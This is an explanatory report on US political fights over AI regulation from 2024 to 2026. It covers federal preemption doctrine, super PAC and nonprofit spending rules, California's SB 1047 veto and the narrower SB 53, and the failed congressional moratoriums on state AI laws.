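# Political spending on AI regulation in the United States and the divisions among AI safety advocates

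## What the dispute is about and how US political money works

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence, so state legislatures have been passing their own. They introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade-group count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Since 2024, AI companies, investors, advocacy groups, unions and both political parties have fought over whether these state laws should stand and how strict a national law should be. They fight in legislatures and, increasingly, in elections. AI-focused political committees had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026).

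### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. In *Federal Preemption*, a primer from Congress's research service, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) distinguish two forms. Preemption is express when a statute specifies which state laws it overrides. It is implied when courts infer from a statute's structure and purpose that it overrides state law. Courts may infer this, for instance, because Congress has regulated a field, such as nuclear safety, so thoroughly that it left the states no room. They may also find that nobody could obey both laws, as would happen if federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%. Or they may find that a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Congress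 can protect chosen categories of state law by adding a savings clause.

How much state law survives depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. Suppose one state requires every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) to undergo an outside audit each year, and Congress then passes a law that requires these companies only to publish a safety plan.

If the federal law is a floor, the state audit requirement stays in force. Developers must publish their safety plans nationwide and also undergo the one state's audit. Other states may add their own audits, and people in states with no AI law gain the published plan. If the federal law is a ceiling, it overrides the audit requirement and bars states from replacing it, so developers only have to publish a plan. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period. If no federal rule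 accompanies it, developers don't have to undergo the audit or publish a safety plan during that period.

If Congress left the question open, judges would have to decide it. A developer can both publish a plan and undergo an audit, so it could not argue that complying with both requirements is impossible. It would have to argue that Congress meant the plan to be the most any government may require. The Supreme Court has accepted arguments of this kind before, as Adkins and colleagues note.

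A federal minimum standard that states can exceed would still leave room for dispute. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to let "more protective" state laws survive the main House bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. For example, a state might require developers to file detailed plans confidentially with its attorney general. It could be hard to say whether that law is more protective, because the plans could contain far more than a public version would but leave the public knowing less.

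Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that only Congress has the authority to preempt state AI laws broadly, because Justice Department lawsuits challenge one state law at a time. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), agrees that the president lacks this authority, though he opposes most of what preemption's supporters want. But according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors in that field. That casts doubt on a moratorium that only orders states to stop legislating.

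### The case for one national rule

A large AI model is the same product in every state. Its developer trains it once, at great expense, and then serves each additional customer cheaply. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, consider this the strongest reason for federal rules on model development, because uniformity is worth more than local choice in a truly national market. They add that judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists whom few state agencies could hire. The federal government already employs some at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

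In January 2026 a coalition of organisations asked Congress to temporarily preempt some state AI laws. Its business argument, set out in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), was that overlapping state rules raise prices and that large firms can absorb the expense while startups cannot. The coalition also argued on democratic grounds that a few big states can in effect set policy for the whole country, though a voter in Texas has no say over the legislature in Sacramento. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours safeguards, accepted that preemption would in principle make rules more consistent and compliance simpler (ARI, 2025).

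Another argument for preemption concerns competition with China. President Trump has argued several times that onerous regulation would slow American companies and help the country's adversaries, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). This supports preemption only if state rules slow developers enough to affect that competition. The R Street coalition asserted that they do but offered no measurement.

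There is also little evidence on cost. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave an example of conflict. Some laws require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data needed to do so. The difficulty is real, but it comes from online-safety law and is little evidence about rules for frontier developers. CCIA's chief economist has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

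### The case for state authority

Supporters of state authority point out that Congress has not acted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at the same debate on 1 December 2026 that states had stepped in for this reason. He doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, and Butler did not expect one in that time either.

States can also experiment. Utah's legislators, for example, are still weighing whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent a conflict of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor. If one state gets this wrong, the effects are mostly limited to that state and others can learn from it, whereas the same mistake by Congress would affect the whole country. The R Street coalition responds that preemption should be temporary, which would give Congress time to write something better. Fiefia criticized one such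 proposal, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Many opponents' biggest fear is that a weak federal law will override a stronger state one. This happened to Vermont, which passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that barred state labelling rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that a broad expert consensus held that the food posed no additional risk, and that many people thought Vermont's labels would confuse shoppers. The case shows that Congress can quickly displace a stronger state rule, but not that the public always loses when it does.

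Food labelling is also a better precedent. When Congress made nutrition labels uniform, it wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress seldom preempts state law without replacing it with a federal rule. They also warn supporters of preemption that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck, a common criticism of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration.

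In September 2025 the same two writers judged that the feared chaos from a patchwork of state laws had not arrived. Forty-one states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, and 22 of the states had legislated against sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented. Knapp (2026), who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, went further. He argued in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that California, New York and Illinois are converging on something close to a national standard. That is a good reply to the claim that companies face fifty contradictory sets of rules, but it also supports the coalition's other complaint, that a few states are governing the rest. Governor Gavin Newsom of California did little to counter that complaint when he went to Washington in November 2026 and offered his state's plan as "a template"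 for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

People in this debate agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. In November 2026, governors of both parties proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI in areas that states already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest a similar line between developing a model and deploying it. Few people in the debate want Congress to take over the rules on how a landlord or a hospital uses AI. The harder dispute is over how much Congress should require of AI developers and whether states may require more.

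### Who wants what

Investors and companies that seek light rules want one federal law to replace state laws on AI development. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* reported that many technology firms praised a March 2026 White House proposal because it would preempt state laws on developer liability and create no new rulemaking agency. The industry is divided, however. OpenAI's president is a major donor to the main network that supports light rules, while Anthropic finances a rival network that favours binding safety rules and has argued that preemption should be read narrowly. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell the products the rules would govern. Light rules would save OpenAI money, while strict rules would burden Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

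AI safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophic harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes human control. They want enforceable duties on frontier developers, and some treat the division of power between Washington and the states as secondary. Knapp wrote that Congress should judge a federal framework by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI.

Consumer and civil-rights groups care more about harms that people already suffer, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Butler's EPIC, which works on privacy and civil liberties, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Child-safety groups want limits on what AI products may do with minors, and they want states to have the right to set those limits. They have allies on nearly every side of the dispute, and even the main House bill on frontier developers exempts protections for minors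 from preemption.

AI populists object to concentrated corporate power, job losses, and data centers that push up electricity bills. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, says they see the problem as who controls AI, not the technology itself. She uses the label only for a mostly Democratic group with support from teachers' unions and counts "MAGA populists" on the right separately, though both groups oppose data centers.

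Among Republicans, Trump and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas want to stop states from burdening AI companies. Representative Jay Obernolte of California would preempt state rules on building AI models but not rules on using them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also wants a national law, but one with its own protections for children and consumers. Other Republicans, such as Fiefia and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, defend state authority against broad preemption. The White House has pressed allies in Florida and Utah to drop state AI legislation, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Democrats are also split over preemption, though less sharply. Jung contrasts Representative Valerie Foushee, who denounced every attempt at preemption, with Senator Maria Cantwell, who supports a uniform federal standard.

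### How the money works

Most of the election money in this dispute goes to independent expenditures, which pay for messages, usually advertisements, that explicitly call for the election or defeat of a named federal candidate. The buyer may not coordinate the message with the candidate or a party. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that this bars them from sharing certain information about strategy or timing. Election law does not treat the spending as a contribution to the candidate, so contribution limits do not apply.

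A super PAC is a committee that exists to make such purchases. Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court let corporations and unions spend their own funds on these advertisements, and in *SpeechNow*, a federal appeals court struck down limits on contributions to committees that only buy them. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, but may not contribute to candidates. It may not accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*, so an AI company with a federal contract cannot fund one from its own accounts.

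A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, must exist primarily to promote social welfare. It may campaign as long as campaigning is not its main activity, but regulators never defined how to measure that, according to PBS's *The Rules That Govern 501(c)(4)s*. In 2016 these groups still had to give the tax authorities, in confidence, the names of donors of $5,000 or more. Chung (2023) of the Congressional Research Service told Congress that they no longer have to. A nonprofit that makes independent expenditures itself must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and may have to name some contributors.

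Super PACs, by contrast, must name their donors, but those names may not show where the money originally came from. If someone gives to a nonprofit and the nonprofit then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor.

The public learns about the spending before it learns about the donors. Under the rules in the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a super PAC must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once they reach $10,000, until the 20th day before an election. After that, until the last day before the vote, the threshold is $1,000 and the deadline is 24 hours. Both deadlines are counted from when the advertisement reaches the public. A super PAC names its donors only in its regular reports, which it files monthly or quarterly, so late donations can pay for television ads that voters see before anyone outside the group knows who gave the money. The reports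 following the November 2026 general election were due on 3 December.

These rules explain much of the disagreement between published totals. A group that announces what it has spent on a race may count polling, staff, or issue advertisements that praise a candidate without asking for a vote, none of which is an independent expenditure. It may also count money it has promised but not yet paid. Federal totals exclude spending on state legislators. Totals compiled from federal filings can also be too high, because committees list each expenditure first in a 24- or 48-hour report and again in the next regular one, and anyone who adds up both counts it twice. The gaps can be large. Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records for one network's support of a Senate candidate in South Carolina, while press reports gave $4.8 million.

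## California's SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024 to 2025

Many of the current alliances over AI regulation date back to SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced it in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, an advocacy group that a 15-year-old founded in 2020; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

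### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered very few models. It covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that modified another company's covered model became a developer under the bill only if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise with inflation.

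SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the act would be a crime when committed by a person. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

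Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release the model if that risk was unreasonable. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

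The bill would have held developers to reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A developer would not have been liable merely because someone used its model in an attack. A court would have considered how good the company's safety protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of rivals with equally powerful models. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

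### The campaign against the bill

Most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats opposed SB 1047, according to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024). The opponents included OpenAI, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it well-intentioned but ill informed.

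The most alarming claim about SB 1047 was that developers could go to jail. Y Combinator asked founders in June 2024 to sign a letter that made this claim, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz made a similar one on a podcast. The claim had a small basis in early drafts of the bill, which required an officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, an officer could have been prosecuted for lying to the state but not for failing to foresee how somebody would misuse a model. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August, which left the claim with no basis, and the text they passed relied on civil suits by the attorney general.

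Opponents also said that the bill would crush startups. If they meant through direct costs, this is hard to believe, because the bill placed no developer duties on a startup that trained a model for less than $100 million or spent less than $10 million modifying someone else's. But startups did have reason to worry about the models they built on. Meta published the weights of its models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download and adapt, and it argued that the bill would discourage this.

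Meta's objection had more support in the bill's text. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, but the duty of reasonable care extended to "derivatives", which included copies that other people had altered. A company that publishes its model's weights can't stop users from removing the safeguards. It would have had to show that releasing the model was reasonable anyway, and nobody knew how a court would rule.

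Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made a different argument in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. He wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Wiener replied, persuasively, that the bill's duties would apply to any company doing business in California, so moving away would achieve little. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, likewise said that SB 1047 would have "stifled AI innovation". These are predictions about how companies would behave, and the bill's text can neither confirm nor refute them.

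### Divisions among supporters of regulation

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. The company objected to the state penalizing developers before any harm had occurred and to a proposed new agency with broad powers over frontier models. In August legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill, so the amendments it sought also reduced its own legal exposure. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company and was in a legal dispute with OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

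Researchers also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI. Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, two prominent computer scientists who worried about the bill's effect on open models, also opposed it.

Other critics favoured regulation but thought catastrophic risk was the wrong priority. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and job losses. A bill on catastrophic risk need not cover those problems, and California was considering other bills that did. But her complaint showed that people who wanted stricter rules for AI companies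 might not support the rules AI safety advocates wanted.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's main reason for the veto was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that any framework should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

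Newsom accepted only part of the opponents' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's complaint that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms can be consistent, since a bill may demand too much of some models and nothing of others, but they left Wiener with little idea of what Newsom would sign.

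### What SB 53 kept and gave up

Newsom asked for recommendations from a group of experts led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on it. The legislature's analysts called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The table compares SB 1047 as it passed with the enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

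| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, testing before release, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
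| Liability | Reasonable care; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general duty of care; liability for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, with damages on top | $1 million per violation |
| Supporters | The three sponsors; Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors; Anthropic; unions; child-safety groups |

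The largest concession in SB 53 was dropping SB 1047's rule against releasing dangerous models. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for misleading the public or breaking their own published commitments. But the law sets no standard for those commitments, so a company can comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

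Wiener gave up more while the legislature was considering SB 53. The final bill dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for companies it covered from $100 million to $500 million. It also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so the law does not protect an outside tester who reports a danger. Instead of publishing risk assessments of models they use only internally, developers send summaries to the state's emergency office in confidence.

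SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, as its incident reporting rules show. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer has to report unauthorized access to the weights only if it results in death or injury, so thieves could copy one of the world's most capable models without the developer having to tell the state.

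After these concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They complained that a "possible paperwork error" could cost $1 million, although the law ties the fine to the severity of the violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

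They had a better argument about the revenue threshold, since a small company can build a dangerous model and Newsom's own experts had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047, yet he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. This suggests that SB 1047's liability provisions and technical duties had mattered more to him than his veto message implied. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, close to the vote on SB 1047. Wiener had already shown that he could get a stronger bill through the legislature, but he needed one that the governor would sign.

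Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the conditions it had attached the year before. Its letter of support praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It added that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did, and that without it companies might cut back on safety to compete. If both claims are true, the law required little change from Anthropic and stopped its rivals from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence that the law is demanding, though its argument for the bill may still be right.

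The list of supporters was much broader than the AI safety movement. It included the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, alongside research groups concerned with catastrophic risk. The committee's analysts noted that some of these organizations may not have had time to reconsider their positions after the last amendments.

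In a letter to Newsom's office, OpenAI asked the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from SB 53's main requirements. The final law makes a much smaller concession. The state may let developers follow a federal rule instead of California's, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

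### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In August 2025, while legislators were negotiating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode and several other critics, including a small watchdog group called the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston.

The subpoenas came out of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its nonprofit mission and governance. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said the brief, along with funding that Encode had not fully disclosed, raised legitimate questions about whether the group was working with OpenAI's competitors. He also said that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI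 lawyer, later said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. He said that Encode had no funding from Musk and that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53. Johnston also denied taking Musk's money. He said that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Calvin published his account only after Newsom signed SB 53, because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

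OpenAI's explanation justifies only some of its requests. Musk is suing the company, so it has an obvious reason to find out whether he is paying its critics, and its subpoena to Encode asked about his role in the group. It is much harder to see why that required Calvin's messages about a state transparency bill. Some people at OpenAI were also uncomfortable. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

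Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not responded. Johnston also did not produce everything OpenAI had requested, but the subpoena still harmed the Midas Project. The Verge reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that every insurer he approached had refused to cover the group's legal costs and at least one had cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. OpenAI had won the Musk case at trial by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

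## The attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While California's legislators were working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. They failed twice in 2025. President Trump then issued an executive order that used lawsuits and the threat of lost funding to discourage state laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main budget bill of 2025. Few people noticed the moratorium until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill and later wrote that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

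The ban would have applied to laws that states had already passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, complained that it would undo protections for children that her legislature had just approved. The legislature had finished its session, so she expected to wait two years before it could respond.

The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said it "preempts with nothing", according to IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025). Representative Jay Obernolte, who had worked with Lieu on the House AI task force, defended it on grounds of government efficiency. The bill also provided half a billion dollars for federal AI purchases, and he thought spending that money made no sense if agencies then had to navigate 50 state approaches. Lieu replied that the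 Commerce Department could modernize without a moratorium. Obernolte's argument would at most justify shielding federal agencies from state AI laws, and the moratorium went much further.

The moratorium also risked breaking the Senate's rules. Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill may not contain provisions that are extraneous to the budget, and a ban on state regulation looked like one. In June the Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending high-speed internet. States that wanted the money would have to comply with the moratorium.

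Gabriel Weil, a law professor who was tracking the provision, called the new broadband money a "fig leaf" in *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, noticed that the revised bill kept the original ban alongside the new condition. He couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or a drafting error.

By then opposition was growing among Republicans. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders that they supported the budget bill but not the moratorium. Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed the moratorium, and Republicans could pass the bill without Democratic votes only if very few of their own senators voted against it. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and Amodei criticized it in the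 New York Times. Transformer noted reports that the White House was annoyed with the company.

Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, tried to save it by negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had criticized it. Their compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of law. It collapsed after Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts an influential right-wing podcast, and others complained to Blackburn's office. At about one in the morning, Blackburn and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate approved it 99 to 1. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium. Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July 2025 without any limit on state AI laws.

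The 99–1 vote shows that Cruz could not assemble a majority for the moratorium, but it doesn't mean that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI freely. If Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, Cruz himself must have voted to remove it. Senators gain little by defending a provision that is certain to lose, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realized "the votes weren't there".

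### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again a few months later through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. In November 2025 Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pushed to include preemption in the bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress that month to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. They stressed the risks to children, Weaver and Cease report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity by the Numbers*.

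In December Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the defeat on the opening offer from Scalise and Cruz, who had again proposed to override state laws without a meaningful federal standard. They were probably willing to negotiate, but their offer united the opposition before talks could begin.

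Transformer clearly welcomed the result, so its account is not neutral, but the industry's behaviour supports it. Nathan Leamer runs an advocacy group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Late in the fight, he endorsed a federal framework that Transformer thought would have seemed too expansive six months earlier. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman had also launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, that August.

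Trump had endorsed the preemption effort shortly after Leamer visited the White House. The timing suggests that the industry's supporters had good access to the president, though it doesn't prove that Leamer persuaded him. Even with Trump's endorsement, the supporters could not get preemption into the bill.

### Why the opponents could act together

The people who defeated preemption had different concerns about AI. Child-safety groups worried about chatbots that exploit children or worsen a mental health crisis. Senator Bernie Sanders worried about jobs, and cited Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within five years. AI safety advocates were most concerned about catastrophic risks from more advanced systems.

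Bannon's wing of the Republican party distrusted the Silicon Valley executives who had become close to Trump, and it had already fought them over visas for foreign technology workers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that some religious conservatives objected because they believe that God gave human beings a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, said it was blasphemous to try to build a mind greater than the human one.

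Some critics of the industry rejected other critics' fears. Roger McNamee, an investor, told Woolf that software that applies statistics to stored data could not threaten humanity's existence. He thought AI companies talked about such risks to make their products appear groundbreaking. He could see catastrophe happening only through mass unemployment followed by a revolution.

While the proposal was to ban state AI laws and put nothing in their place, its opponents did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state with a few protections for children, while Sanders wanted much tighter control of the companies. The moratorium threatened laws that each of them valued and offered neither anything in exchange, so neither had a reason to stop opposing it.

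Opponents of preemption would find it harder to stay united against a bill that included substantial federal rules. AI safety advocates might accept weaker state powers in return for binding duties on frontier developers. Child-safety groups might drop their opposition if the bill preserved state protections for children. Republicans who objected on grounds of states' rights would have less reason to compromise, since even a strong federal law would take power from the states.

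The two senators who led the effort to remove the moratorium show how quickly people could divide over such a bill. Cantwell supports a uniform federal standard, and within nine months of the vote Blackburn had drafted her own bill that would override some state AI laws.

### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, soon after the defense-bill effort failed, Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025) explains that the order did not by itself preempt any state laws. Companies still had to obey those laws unless a court blocked them.

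The order mainly gave agencies assignments. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order suggested arguing that state laws unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already preempted them. The task force could also use any other legal ground. The preemption argument is difficult to make because the federal government has so few AI rules for a state law to conflict with.

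The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a review of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones. It also had to announce that states with such laws would lose access to some of their remaining broadband money. This funding condition revived the idea behind the Senate's version of the moratorium, which Congress had rejected. Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado and other members of Congress wrote to the department in support of its review, arguing that general laws already protected consumers from many AI risks.

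The order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state laws that make companies alter an AI model's "truthful outputs". It also required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, but only after Commerce had published its review. Finally, it called for a legislative proposal that the White House could send to Congress.

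The Next Web lists three exemptions from preemption in the order: child-safety protections, local zoning of data centers, and state governments' own purchases of AI. The first two addressed the concerns of child-safety groups and of people fighting data centers in their communities, so both could weaken the alliance that had defeated preemption in Congress. But because the order itself preempted nothing, the exemptions had little immediate legal effect and would matter mainly if Congress wrote them into federal law.

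### The legislative framework of March 2026

The White House published its proposed framework on 20 March 2026. It recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its seven headings were child protection, AI infrastructure, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce preparation and preemption. None was devoted to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

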